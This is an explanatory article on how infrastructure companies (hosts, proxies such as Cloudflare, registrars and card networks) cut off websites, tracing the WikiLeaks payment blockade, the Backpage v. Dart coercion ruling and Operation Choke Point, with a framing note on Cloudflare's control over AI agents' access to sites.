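# When Cloudflare, domain registrars and payment companies cut off websites, and what this suggests about control over AI agents' access

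## The companies a website depends on, and what each can switch off

A website depends on infrastructure companies, which have no part in writing or publishing it. One registers its name, another keeps its files on a server, another protects that server from attack, and several more carry a reader's donation from a payment card to the site's bank account. Depending on which company drops the site, readers cannot reach it, attackers can easily bring it down, or supporters cannot pay it.

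A cut-off is an infrastructure company's decision to stop serving a particular site, organisation or AI agent. The best-known targets since 2010 include WikiLeaks, which published leaked US government documents; the neo-Nazi site The Daily Stormer; and Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users became notorious for harassment. In 2025 and 2026, some of the same companies also began sorting the AI programs that visit their customers' websites. Cloudflare, a US company whose network sits between visitors and millions of sites, is the main example of a company that does both.

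### One page and one donation

Suppose a small news site under a .com name rents a server and takes donations by card. A reader types in its address.

The browser first needs the numeric address that belongs to the name. It sends a query to a resolver, usually run by the reader's internet provider or a company such as Google. The resolver looks up the name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, starting from the registry, the company that keeps the master list for one ending, such as Verisign for .com. The site's owner registers and renews the name through a registrar, such as GoDaddy or Tucows, which submits the site's entry to that list. The entry gives only the names of the machines that hold the site's address. A DNS provider runs those machines, which return the address to the resolver.

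If the site uses a reverse proxy, this address leads to the proxy instead of the site's own server. A reverse proxy is a network, such as Cloudflare's or Akamai's, that passes traffic between visitors and that server and filters out attacks. It sends visitors either a stored copy of the page or a fresh one from the host, the company that runs the server with the site's files. Transit providers such as NTT carry traffic between the host and the rest of the internet. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, listed eleven kinds of participant in delivering web content, from authors to browsers, and asked which should regulate it.

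The reader now gives $20. The payment page sends the card details to a processor, the company that supplies the checkout. The processor forwards the request to an acquirer, the bank or processor that handles card payments for merchants and is responsible to the card network for them. One firm often does both jobs. The acquirer sends the request through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the reader the card. That bank approves or declines the payment, and its response returns by the same route within seconds. The money arrives later, minus fees.

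Any of these companies can break the chain, but the damage differs a good deal. The times below are rough and vary between providers.

| Company | What a cut-off does | How fast | How easily the site can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Takes the content itself offline | At once | Hours to days, if the owner kept a backup |
| Transit provider | Disconnects the host's network, or blocks some addresses on it | Minutes | Little trouble if the host has a second transit provider; otherwise the site must change hosts |
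| Reverse proxy | Removes the shield and leaves the content on the host | Minutes | Easy for a quiet site, hard for one under attack |
| DNS provider | Stops the name from leading to the site | Minutes to hours, as stored answers expire | Hours, if the owner can still change the name's settings |
| Registrar | Suspends the name or blocks its transfer | Minutes to about two days | Days, if the registrar permits a transfer |
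| Registry | Suspends the name whatever the registrar wants | Minutes to about two days | Only with a new name, under an ending that another registry runs |
| Processor | Closes the checkout | At once | Days |
| Acquirer | Ends card payments to the site | At once | Days to weeks, and much longer for a blacklisted merchant |
| Card network | Shuts the site out of one brand of card at every acquirer | Days or weeks, through acquirers | Not at all within that brand |
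| Issuing bank | Declines payments from its own cardholders | At once | No need: other banks' cards still work |

### Losing the host or the proxy

A website's host can delete one page and leave the rest of the site up, but Cloudflare usually can't. Justin Paine explained in *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* (2019) that Cloudflare, as a proxy, can withdraw its service only from an entire domain or subdomain, so acting on a complaint about one post in a large forum would remove protection from everyone else's posts too. The company therefore forwards most complaints to the site's owner and host. According to Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse*, it also gives the host the server's IP address to help locate the material. Cloudflare does remove content when it is itself the host, as it is for some video and web-page products.

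Cloudflare can act on individual pages to some extent. Paine also described warnings that it puts in front of individual phishing pages, which imitate a real site to steal passwords. Since every request passes through the proxy, Cloudflare could presumably refuse to deliver a single page in much the same way. If so, the all-or-nothing choice is at least partly a matter of policy.

After a proxy cut-off, the site's files stay where they were, and the owner can make the site reachable again by pointing its name straight at the host. If the proxy company also supplied the DNS, as Cloudflare often does, the owner has to appoint a new DNS provider first. The site does lose its defence against a DDoS attack, which floods a site with traffic from many machines until nobody can reach it. A large proxy spreads the flood over many data centres and discards the junk requests, while a rented server has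 one connection of limited size, which the flood fills. The proxy also kept the server's own address out of the public directory. Without the proxy, the owner must publish that address, and attackers can then target the server directly. The host is also unlikely to tolerate attacks for long, since an attack on one customer can slow down the others.

How much losing its proxy harms a site depends on whether anyone wants to attack it. A village choir's site might only load more slowly. Prince maintained that attacks had grown so large by 2017 that a site that upset anyone would go down without a network like Cloudflare's in front of it. Cloudflare's *Unpacking the Stack and Addressing Complaints about Content* (2019) said that "only a handful" of companies had big enough networks. Cloudflare sells this protection, so it has an interest in calling it indispensable, although the same claim makes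 its own cut-offs look more serious.

### Losing the name

A registrar suspends a name by adding the code clientHold to its record at the registry, which then leaves the name out of the DNS. The server may still be running, but the name no longer leads to it. Some readers can get through for another day or two because resolvers store old answers. *EPP Status Codes*, published by ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, explains clientHold and the other standard codes. A registry can also suspend a name on its own initiative with the code serverHold, and registry codes override the registrar's.

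Another code, clientTransferProhibited, makes the registry reject any request to move the name to a different registrar. Owners often want this because it stops thieves from taking the name. But if the registrar also sets clientHold, the name stops working and the owner cannot move it until the registrar removes the transfer lock. The code alone does not show why the registrar set it, according to the *EPP status reason product paper* from Nominet, the .uk registry. Deletion is slower than suspension, because the registry keeps a deleted name for 30 days, during which the owner can recover it through the registrar. Five days after that, anyone may register it.

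The contracts behind these codes give registrars wide discretion. Cloudflare's *Domain Registration Agreement* (2026) allows the company to cancel, suspend, redirect or lock a name in its "unlimited and sole discretion" for any of seven reasons. These include preventing legal liability, stopping "abusive" use, and complying with court orders or "requests of law enforcement", so a police request can be enough. The contract permits much more than the practice Paine described in 2019, when Cloudflare would typically suspend a name only at the direction of the registry, or over abuse that the registry or ICANN had raised.

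Buying several services from one company makes leaving harder. Cloudflare's registrar customers must use its DNS servers unless they move their domain to another registrar. They cannot do that in the first 60 days after registration, and after that a transfer can take up to five business days, or longer if Cloudflare has concerns about fraud. A site that gets its domain, DNS and proxy from Cloudflare could lose all three at the same time.

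### Losing card payments

Processors and acquirers hold the merchant's accounts and can close them. Card networks usually have no contract with the merchant, so they exercise their power through acquirers, which must follow a network's rules to handle its cards.

Mastercard (2025) bars any transaction that is illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks. The rule gives examples, such as images of non-consensual sex, and then extends to any other material that Mastercard "deems unacceptable to sell". An acquirer that fails to act promptly on a notice about a merchant, or that receives several, can face an outside audit at its own expense. Mastercard can also charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that breaks the rule. The alternative is $2,500 a day, counted from the first day of the practice, if the acquirer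 can prove that it began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice. (Eighty days at that rate comes to the same $200,000.)

Those sums are large compared with what an acquirer earns from a small site. An acquirer that keeps half a percent of a site's card payments would have to process $40 million for that site to earn back one $200,000 charge. Acquirers therefore probably drop some lawful merchants before Mastercard asks them to, and the record of those decisions would not show Mastercard's influence.

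Visa's system is broadly similar. Its rules make acquirers responsible for overseeing their merchants and the agents that bring them in. According to *Visa Integrity Risk Program*, a guide from the payment processor Nuvei, Visa also classes some lawful lines of business as "High Integrity Risk" and may impose charges when it finds a breach.

Acquirers can pass fines down to the merchant, according to LegitScript, a company that screens merchants for the payments industry. The merchant also goes into a database of accounts that acquirers closed in the previous five years, which makes a new account hard to get. Mastercard's version is called MATCH, and Mastercard can list a merchant there itself. So a site that loses its processor after a private dispute can often find another within days, but every acquirer may refuse a listed site for the same reason, leaving it with bank transfers, cryptocurrency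 or cash sent by post.

### Why the companies may refuse a customer

In the United States, an infrastructure company can usually drop a lawful website without breaking any law. Much of this freedom comes from its contracts. Prince noted in 2017 that Cloudflare's terms reserved the right to terminate users of its network "at our sole discretion". Large customers can get better terms. Cloudflare's *Enterprise Subscription Agreement* (2025) gives a customer 30 days to fix a correctable breach before Cloudflare may terminate. Cloudflare may still suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer's use is harming the network or other customers, or that the law requires suspension.

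A customer who thinks a cut-off was wrongful has little to gain by suing. The enterprise agreement limits Cloudflare's liability to the fees of the previous twelve months, and the registration agreement excludes liability for losses from a suspended domain name. Customers on standard self-service terms also agree to arbitration and give up jury trials and class actions.

The First Amendment does not help the site either, because it restrains the government and not private firms. A hosting company may refuse to serve even a newspaper, though anti-discrimination laws cover some refusals. Government officials may themselves violate the Constitution if they coerce a company into acting against someone's speech.

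Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online service providers from most liability for what other people publish through them, so a company that keeps serving an offensive site is seldom liable for its content. The law also protects providers that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable, which gives the company a defence if it drops the site.

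The law therefore leaves most of these decisions to the companies. Cloudflare argued in a 2019 post that infrastructure companies should not use this freedom to judge content. It compared them to electricity suppliers and parcel carriers, and contrasted them with search engines and social networks, whose business is to select what people see. For basic services, it wanted outside bodies to set the rules and decide the cases. Cloudflare conceded that, given what it sells, it might have been "looking for this distinction". It also gave an argument that does not depend on its own interests. Someone banned from every social network can still start a website, but only if infrastructure companies will serve it.

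### From websites to AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone, such as comparing prices or booking a flight, and many of these tasks require visiting websites. A reverse proxy already inspects every visitor to the sites behind it, and it can block an agent as easily as an attacker. The agent access switch is the power to decide, for many websites at once, whether an AI agent may enter. Cloudflare has a version of this power, partly through Verified status, its label for bots and agents that it judges honest about their identity and not abusive. The power is new, so the best evidence of how a company might use it comes from past cases in which such companies cut off websites.

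### What to ask of each case

It matters whether a cut-off was demanded by officials, campaigners, the company's own customers or nobody outside the company. The trigger can be something other than the demand, since a company may receive complaints for years and then act within hours of a single event. The company's stated reason is evidence of what it wanted the public to believe, and may not match what it did. Notice matters because a site with two weeks' warning can arrange a new provider instead of going offline.

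Cut-offs also differ in whether a statute or court order required them or there was only informal government pressure, meaning demands from officials without that legal backing. Afterwards, some sites disappear and others return within days through another provider. Sometimes the users move to a different platform. Both kinds of move are called displacement, and how often it happens largely determines how much power these companies have.

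## WikiLeaks loses its hosting, domain name and card payments, 2010–2013

WikiLeaks lost its host, its DNS provider and most of its ways of taking donations within three weeks. The organisation, led by the Australian Julian Assange, had obtained 251,287 cables between the US State Department and its embassies. On 28 November 2010 five news organisations, including The Guardian and The New York Times, began publishing stories based on them. WikiLeaks posted the cables these outlets had used, mostly with the outlets' redactions.

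In *A Free Irresponsible Press* (2011), the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler found that WikiLeaks released only a few hundred cables in the first month or so. Yet 68 of the 111 American newspaper stories he classified stated as fact that it had released thousands of cables or the whole set. Amazon soon made the same mistake when it explained why it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks.

### The first three weeks

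A DDoS attack hit the WikiLeaks site within hours of the first release. WikiLeaks moved its files to Amazon's hosting service, which was big enough to absorb the traffic. But the move meant that an American company could now take the site down by itself.

Benkler dated most of the cut-offs that followed, and Daly (2014), in *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression*, collected the companies' reasons.

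| December 2010 | Company | What it stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon | Hosting | WikiLeaks had no rights to the documents and might injure people named in them |
| By 2 | Tableau Software | Charts of the cables | A senator's request, and a possible breach of its terms |
| By 3 | EveryDNS | DNS for wikileaks.org | Attacks on the site threatened its other customers |
| 3 or 4 | PayPal | The donation account | Its policy against encouraging illegal activity |
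| 6 | Mastercard | Card payments | WikiLeaks was engaging in illegal activity |
| 6 | PostFinance, a Swiss bank | Assange's personal account | Assange had given a false place of residence |
| 7 | Visa | Card payments | Breach of its terms |
| 17 | Bank of America | Payments to WikiLeaks | A "reasonable belief" that WikiLeaks might be breaching its payment policies |
| 20 | Apple | An outside developer's WikiLeaks app | Apps must obey local law and not endanger people |

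WikiLeaks also says the money-transfer company Western Union blocked donations that December, according to WL Central's *News Archive* (2012). Daly's list omits Western Union, and the company's reason for blocking donations is unclear.

### How the site stayed up

WikiLeaks had spotty service for a morning after Amazon stopped hosting it, PBS's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010) reported. The site then ran from servers in Sweden and France. When EveryDNS stopped providing DNS service for wikileaks.org, that address stopped working. Within hours WikiLeaks was back at wikileaks.ch, which the Swiss Pirate Party had registered months before, and it shared the new address on Twitter. Switch, the company that manages Swiss domain names, refused to take down wikileaks.ch despite US and French pressure. WikiLeaks then set up fourteen DNS servers in several countries so that no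 single provider could cut it off in the same way.

France's industry minister, Éric Besson, called on internet companies not to host the cables. Two days later the copy at the French host OVH went offline, and WikiLeaks turned to a server belonging to the Swedish Pirate Party. Attackers flooded that server with traffic too, but with little effect. Meanwhile, supporters put copies of the site, known as mirrors, on other servers. Daly concluded that the attempts to keep the public from reading the cables had failed.

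EveryDNS probably has the most believable explanation of the group. The attacks were real and could have slowed service for its other customers. Amazon had fended off the attacks, so it could not use this excuse and did not try to.

### What officials had asked Amazon

Joe Lieberman, the chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, had called earlier that week for the federal government to shut WikiLeaks down. In Benkler's account, Lieberman publicly told companies to drop WikiLeaks and Amazon obeyed the same day. The committee's *Amazon Severs Ties With Wikileaks* gives a different sequence of events. Committee staff read in the press that Amazon was the host and contacted the company on Tuesday 30 November "for an explanation". On Wednesday morning Amazon told them it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks. Lieberman then praised the decision and called on "any other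 company or organization" hosting WikiLeaks to follow.

So the public call cannot have caused Amazon to cut off WikiLeaks. The only thing documented before the cut-off is a question from the staff of a powerful senator whose opinion of WikiLeaks was publicly known. It is unknown whether they also asked for the site to be removed.

Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted it to stop hosting WikiLeaks. Its statement, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), cited two of its terms of service: customers must own or control the rights to their content, and the content must not injure anyone. On the first, Boing Boing objected that documents written by US government employees carry no copyright. On the second, Amazon argued that WikiLeaks could not have carefully redacted the 250,000 documents it "is publishing". WikiLeaks had published only 272 by 30 November. Amazon may have been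 thinking of the cables still to come, but it wrote as if WikiLeaks were already publishing the full set unredacted.

WikiLeaks accused Amazon of lying about its motives. Rainey Reitman and Marcia Hofmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought at the time that it was impossible to know whether the Senate inquiry had caused the decision. The inquiry probably had some influence, since Amazon acted within about a day of the staff's call. But it may simply have drawn Amazon's attention to a customer it had not noticed, because Amazon did not screen its customers in advance.

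Tableau, which makes software for displaying data, is a much clearer case. It acknowledged that it had removed WikiLeaks' charts after Lieberman's public request, which had no legal force.

### PayPal and the State Department's letter

In its first notice, dated 3 December, PayPal gave only the policy reason (Picayune Item, *PayPal cuts WikiLeaks from money flow*, 2010). On 8 December Osama Bedier, a PayPal vice-president, was blunter at a conference in Paris, saying, "State Dept told us these were illegal activities." He also spoke of making sure "that we protect our brand" (The Hindu). Philip Crowley, the State Department's head of public affairs, replied on Twitter that the government had not written to PayPal to request any action (RNZ, *PayPal says it cut WikiLeaks on US advice*, 2010).

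Both statements make sense because PayPal had seen a public copy of the letter, which the U.S. State Department (2010) had sent to Assange and his lawyer on 27 November, the day before the cables came out. PayPal's general counsel, John Muller, soon corrected Bedier. He wrote in *Updated Statement about WikiLeaks from PayPal General Counsel, John Muller* that no government body had contacted PayPal and that the company had reviewed the account after the department publicised its letter.

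The letter, signed by the department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, demanded that WikiLeaks stop publishing, return the documents and delete its copies. Benkler read it as a careful insinuation that called the leak illegal but did not say the same of publication. The letter went somewhat further than that, saying that while WikiLeaks held the material, "the violation of the law is ongoing", and that by giving the cables to newspapers WikiLeaks was "furthering the illegal dissemination" of them. A compliance officer at PayPal could fairly have read this as an accusation against the company's customer, but it was only an accusation and cited no statute.

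Muller's final justification was that PayPal believed WikiLeaks was encouraging sources to release classified material, which was probably illegal for those sources. Koh's letter did not mention encouraging sources. WikiLeaks had also been inviting leaks for years while PayPal carried its donations; the company had restricted the account in 2008 and 2009 for other reasons and restored it each time. It looks from this sequence as though the government's letter led PayPal to find a violation in conduct it had long tolerated, though Muller maintained that political concerns played no part. PayPal did release the money left in the account to the foundation that had been collecting it.

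### Mastercard, Visa and the sanctions list

The evidence of official contact with Mastercard comes from Assange's side. In 2012 he said that Mastercard had admitted, in papers filed with the European Commission, to speaking with the staffs of Lieberman and of Peter King, a Republican congressman. Boing Boing's *Assange blames right-wing US pols for funding block* (2012) carried the claim from Reuters. In its press release, WikiLeaks said the conversations were with the two politicians themselves and described the papers as heavily redacted. It is unclear whether the conversations took place before Mastercard's decision on 6 December. Lieberman publicly defended the company a few days later, when hackers attacked its website, so there would have been a reason to talk then too.

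Neither Benkler nor Daly records a specific request to Visa or Bank of America. Bank of America may have had its own motive, since it was rumoured to be the subject of WikiLeaks' next release. Benkler suspected that the other companies' decisions to cut off WikiLeaks had given the bank an excuse to do the same.

The US government had one formal way to force all of these companies to cut off WikiLeaks, which was to put it on the Treasury's sanctions list. People and companies under US jurisdiction may not do business with anyone on that list. On 12 January 2011 King asked the Treasury secretary, Timothy Geithner, to add WikiLeaks and Assange. In the letter, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *King Calls on Treasury Secretary Geithner to Act to Disrupt WikiLeaks* (2011), he approved of Amazon, PayPal and Visa's decisions to withdraw, but complained that the publisher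 Alfred A. Knopf had since agreed to pay Assange about $1 million for a book.

The Treasury declined within days. A spokesperson quoted in The Hill's *Treasury* said it did "not have evidence at this time" that either met the criteria. Assange later described this as a finding that there was no lawful excuse for the blockade, which is more than the Treasury said. The refusal does show that no US sanction required the companies to stop service, but they did not resume it afterwards.

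No court had found WikiLeaks guilty of anything, either. Two years later, the Australian news site Crikey wrote that nobody anywhere had yet brought a prosecution over WikiLeaks' publishing or sourcing of the cables.

### What the payment blockade cost

WikiLeaks replaced its servers and domain name within hours, but had more trouble replacing Visa and Mastercard. Supporters could still send money through a German bank, an Icelandic bank or the Icelandic hosting company DataCell, pay Assange's British lawyer through PayPal, or use Xipwire, a mobile payment company. Benkler judged these routes less efficient and thought that having to use them did real damage.

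The size of the damage is hard to establish because the figures are WikiLeaks' own. Commenting on a draft of Benkler's article in 2011, Assange put the loss at 80 to 90% of revenue and at least $5 million. WikiLeaks later put it at 95% of revenue. It estimated the loss at $15 million in July 2011, according to Finextra's *WikiLeaks files anti-trust complaint against Visa and MasterCard*, and at more than $50 million by November 2012. That month, Finextra's *European Commission says WikiLeaks blockade does not break anti-trust rules* (2012) still gave a figure of over $20 million.

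The $15 million and the $50 million both come to a little over $2 million a month since December 2010. WikiLeaks therefore seems to have assumed that donors would have kept giving at the same high rate for two years. Donations to a publisher of leaks presumably peak when it is in the news, so the true loss was probably a good deal smaller. Assange also mentioned in his comment on the draft that WikiLeaks could by then take PayPal, Visa and Mastercard payments again "through the appropriate proxies", which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 95%.

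Other signs also suggest serious harm. WikiLeaks suspended publishing in October 2011 and blamed the blockade. Assange told reporters in 2012 that staff had taken a 40% pay cut, according to The Independent. These statements also come from WikiLeaks, but an organisation whose purpose is publishing is unlikely to have stopped just to win sympathy.

The activist network Anonymous quickly retaliated in support of WikiLeaks, launching DDoS attacks on PayPal and Mastercard in December 2010. MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010) reported that PayPal's site was working normally two days after it was attacked. Benkler thought the attacks made it easier to portray WikiLeaks as dangerous, but Assange believed they had won more support than they lost.

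The Freedom of the Press Foundation gave donors a way around the blockade. Its founders, who included the journalist Glenn Greenwald, set it up in 2012 so that the US government could never again cut off an independent publisher's funding in this way. Donors paid the foundation, which passed the money to WikiLeaks, so the card companies were dealing with a different merchant. According to the foundation, its board concluded in late 2017 that the blockade by Visa, Mastercard and PayPal was over and had "likely" been over for some time. The foundation stopped collecting for WikiLeaks in January 2018 and sent donors to the Wau Holland foundation in Germany, which had handled the donations before. The board could not say when the blockade had ended, which suggests that the companies lifted it without announcing anything.

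### DataCell v. Valitor

WikiLeaks' clearest legal victory came from a contract between other companies. On 18 October 2010, before WikiLeaks began publishing the cables, DataCell signed with the payment companies Teller, in Denmark, and Korta, in Iceland, to collect donations for WikiLeaks. Emptywheel's *The WikiLeaks Suit Against Visa and MasterCard* (2011) recounted that both ended the service on 7 December, the day of Visa's cut-off. This also threatened card payments for DataCell's other customers. Assange said in Democracy Now!'s *WikiLeaks Sues Credit Card Companies* that Teller had investigated and found no breach of Visa's rules.

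In June 2011 DataCell tried again with Valitor, an Icelandic acquirer formerly called Visa Iceland. Valitor tested, certified and opened the payment gateway but closed it almost immediately, and DataCell sued.

A contract claim suited DataCell because the court did not have to decide whether publishing the cables was legal or whether a private company can violate free speech, questions WikiLeaks was likely to lose on or spend years arguing over. Valitor had promised to process DataCell's payments, so it needed a ground for stopping. It argued, in effect, that the card networks would not allow payments to WikiLeaks. According to a summary by the Slashdot contributor mordur, in *Icelandic Court Rules*, the district court in Reykjavík held in July 2012 that Valitor had failed to prove this. The court ordered Valitor to reopen the gateway within 14 days or pay 800,000 kronur for each day of delay.

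Valitor appealed and lost. On 24 April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court called the refusal "baseless" and gave the company 15 days to comply or face the same daily fine. American Banker's *Iceland’s Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments* converted the fine to $6,800 a day, which would have come to about $2.5 million over a year.

The order bound only Valitor, and the card networks could in principle have kept using their rules to pressure it. But in July 2013 WikiLeaks announced that Mastercard had "broken ranks" and told Valitor so. If that is right, a court order against one small acquirer led a global network to change course after two years of protest had failed to. The dispute over compensation continued, and in 2015 an Icelandic court rejected an attempt by DataCell and a WikiLeaks company to have Valitor declared insolvent over the money, as Vísir's *Wikileaks collectors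 request denied* reported.

### The complaint to the European Commission

DataCell also complained to the European Commission in July 2011. It argued that the card companies had either acted as a cartel or abused a dominant position, both of which EU competition law forbids.

In a preliminary letter of October 2012, which Daly examined, the Commission found an infringement unlikely. Its main reason was that competition law protects markets, not individual firms that are excluded from them. DataCell could keep taking card payments for everyone except WikiLeaks, and even if it left the business, the effect on a "global and fragmented" market would be very small. The Commission also accepted that the card companies probably had a good reason to refuse, which was to avoid "the risk of criminal liability or harm to the schemes' brands". NDTV's *Card firms' block on WikiLeaks did not break rules*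 reported a spokesman as saying that the Commission would consider new information from DataCell before making a final decision. Daly, writing in 2014, mentions only the preliminary decision.

The European Parliament was more sympathetic, and on 20 November 2012 it called for "objective rules" on when card schemes may refuse to accept payments, according to Law in Action's *Who is the Master of Mastercard?*. WikiLeaks presented the vote as the start of legislation to protect it, but the text was a resolution, which changed nothing by itself.

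### The case for the companies

Visa Europe made the best argument for the blockade. It told the Commission that the legal position of WikiLeaks was "uncertain" and that it would keep payments suspended until someone settled the question. A payment company cannot try a customer itself, and if the State Department's chief lawyer has publicly accused that customer of a continuing violation of the law, the company risks liability by carrying on and loses very little by stopping. PayPal added that its use policy was also part of its agreements with the firms that let it process payments, so tolerating WikiLeaks might have put PayPal's own access at risk. The legal concern had some basis, since Assange pleaded guilty in a US court in 2024 to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence documents.

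Daly thought that a US company dropping WikiLeaks might even be exercising its own First Amendment right to free expression.

Crikey pointed out that Visa's suspension could last forever, because no court issues rulings that would show a publisher had been "finally determined" to be innocent. Visa had cited a statement by Australia's attorney-general that obtaining the cables probably involved illegal acts, but the Australian police had already concluded that WikiLeaks broke no Australian law. Crikey added that News International, the British newspaper group, had admitted in court to phone hacking but kept its card payments.

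The companies' reasoning would also have applied to newspapers such as The New York Times, which held and published the same classified cables. Boing Boing asked whether Amazon would remove the Kindle editions of papers that had printed them, as Amazon's reading of its own terms would have required. Legal risk alone therefore does not explain the blockade. WikiLeaks was small, foreign and unpopular in Washington, and the companies had much less to lose by dropping it than by dropping a newspaper.

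### Benkler's analysis

This difference in treatment is central to Benkler's account. Politicians and commentators had described WikiLeaks in the language of the war on terror. Vice-President Joe Biden called Assange "more like a high-tech terrorist" than the source of another Pentagon Papers, and King wanted WikiLeaks declared a foreign terrorist organisation. Benkler argued that Visa's and Mastercard's decisions are hard to understand without that background, because banks view a terrorist group very differently from a disliked publisher.

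Benkler thought officials and companies had reacted to one another rather than followed a single plan run from the White House. Most of what each did was lawful, but together they achieved something the First Amendment would almost certainly have stopped the government from ordering. Because a company made each decision, there was no government order for a judge to review. Benkler called this an extralegal public-private partnership and compared it to the blacklists of the McCarthy era, when private employers did the firing.

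Amazon had stopped hosting WikiLeaks before Lieberman's public call, and PayPal had received no request at all. These facts weaken part of the story, but they do less damage to the main argument, which doesn't depend on explicit orders because a company that can guess what officials want may act before anyone asks.

Benkler thought a suit against the officials was unlikely to succeed, because US courts make it hard to prove that informal government pressure violates the Constitution. A claim that Lieberman had wrongfully interfered with WikiLeaks' contracts had a slightly better chance, though WikiLeaks would have to prove that the interference was improper and had caused the cut-offs. Even a weak case might be worth bringing if it lasted long enough to force the disclosure of private communications between officials and companies.

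Benkler's preferred remedy was a legal duty on hosts, DNS providers and payment companies to keep serving a customer unless the customer had clearly broken the contract or the company had a pressing need to stop. EveryDNS might have qualified for the second exception, because attacks on WikiLeaks were also affecting its other customers. Amazon would have had to defend its reading of its terms in court. The duty would also protect companies from political pressure, because they could tell a senator that the law required them to wait for a court order.

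The Icelandic judgments show that a duty of this kind can work, at least where a contract already supplies one. American customers are in a worse position. Amazon's terms, which it changed five days after dropping WikiLeaks, let it end service immediately if it decided "in our sole discretion" that a customer might be using the service for something illegal. Benkler hoped that judges would interpret such clauses against the company that wrote them and require it to act in good faith. Without such a ruling, an American host in Valitor's place would have to prove very little.

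## Officials write to payment companies, and US courts set a limit, 2013–2025

Benkler expected any suit against officials over the WikiLeaks cut-offs to fail. Four years later Backpage, a classified ads website that carried many ads for prostitution, won a similar suit over a sheriff's letter to Visa and Mastercard.

As with WikiLeaks, the card companies had little to lose by dropping Backpage and possibly a great deal to lose by keeping it. In the appeal ruling, *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, Posner (2015) put Backpage's 2014 revenue at $135 million and the combined net revenue of Visa and Mastercard at more than $22 billion. The networks keep only a small fraction of each payment. If all of Backpage's revenue had come by card and they had kept 0.25% of it, they would have shared about $340,000. Legal fees for one serious inquiry could easily exceed that.

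### The sheriff's letter

Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued Craigslist over its adult ads, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2009. With Backpage, he targeted the site's payments instead. *Backpage.com, LLC v. Dart* (2015), the trial ruling from the Northern District of Illinois, describes a May 2015 memo in which his staff proposed approaching the card companies. The staff noted that banks that knowingly allow illegal transactions risk fines and money-laundering prosecutions.

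On 29 June Dart wrote on his office's letterhead to the chief executives and boards of both networks, with copies to their largest investors. He asked the networks to "immediately cease and desist" from letting their cards pay for ads on sites like Backpage. He cited the federal money-laundering statute and asked for the name of a contact within a week.

Dart's staff began calling and emailing almost immediately. On 30 June his communications director told Visa that the tone of the next morning's press conference would "change considerably" if Visa cut ties with Backpage. Mastercard told Dart's office the same day that an acquirer had dropped the site. Visa announced its own withdrawal on 1 July. Dart's press release said that his "demand" had compelled both companies to act. They withdrew from the entire site, although adult ads were only one of its eleven sections.

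One Visa employee wrote that the sheriff's messages "could easily be taken for blackmail". A colleague replied that he had told Dart's office to tone down the threatening language. Someone at Mastercard proposed in an internal message to "hide behind" the law enforcement referral, partly to avoid embarrassment if Backpage found another acquirer. Acquirers asked both networks whether they could take Backpage back, so at least some of them had dropped the site because of the networks, not because they objected to it themselves.

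Backpage made its ads free and promoted Bitcoin and credits that customers could buy by post, and the number of ads went up. Dart then asked the FBI and the chief postal inspector to look into the post office box that received the money.

### Why the appeal court found coercion

The trial judge, John Tharp, thought a jury could just about read the letter as a threat of official action. He still refused Backpage an injunction because he believed the companies had stopped serving it for their own reasons. American Express had stopped allowing its cards to be used in the adult section in April, without hearing from Dart. A Liechtenstein bank that handled Mastercard payments for Backpage had decided on 23 June, six days before the letter, to close the account at the end of July. A Visa executive swore that the company had never felt threatened.

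Posner reversed the decision that November. He reasoned that what Backpage sold had been well known for years, so companies leaving out of distaste would have left long before. The card networks had not acted on complaints from private citizens, but they acted within two days of Sheriff Dart's letter. Posner gave Visa's sworn denial little weight, since no executive would want to admit to being afraid. Dart had no power to prosecute the networks, but he could urge other agencies to do so.

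Posner also worried that Tharp's reasoning would let an official attach a moral denunciation to every threat. The company, reluctant to admit that it had given in, would then say that the denunciation had persuaded it. The court barred Dart from threatening payment companies over Backpage and made him send the order to everyone who had received his letter.

Posner called the causality "obvious", which overstates the evidence about Mastercard. He did not discuss American Express or the Liechtenstein bank, and the letter may only have made Mastercard act sooner. The evidence about Visa is stronger, but Visa moved quickly because it did not want to be the one holdout at the press conference, and courts generally allow officials to threaten bad publicity. Still, the same office had mentioned money laundering the day before, and Visa could hardly have considered the two messages separately.

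The ruling protected the lawful ads on Backpage but did not find the rest of its business legal. Tharp had found that the adult section overwhelmingly advertised prostitution, including that of children. Dart's officers had answered ads there in more than 800 sting operations and made arrests every time. Backpage closed the section in January 2017, while the Senate was investigating the company. Prosecutors later brought the kind of criminal case that Dart had only hinted at in his letter, and federal authorities seized the whole site in April 2018. Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. He admitted that Backpage had disguised its card payments after banks and card companies refused its business.

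### Operation Choke Point

Operation Choke Point, which the US Justice Department began in 2013, pressured banks over whole lines of business, whereas Dart had targeted a single site.

The case for putting pressure on banks and payment processors was fraud prevention. A swindler who has tricked people into giving their account numbers still needs a bank to collect the money. The bank can see warning signs, such as an unusually high share of payments returned because customers never authorised them. Stopping one careless bank or processor can therefore stop many frauds whose operators are hard to find. Prosecutors sent subpoenas to banks and processors, and in January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored such signs.

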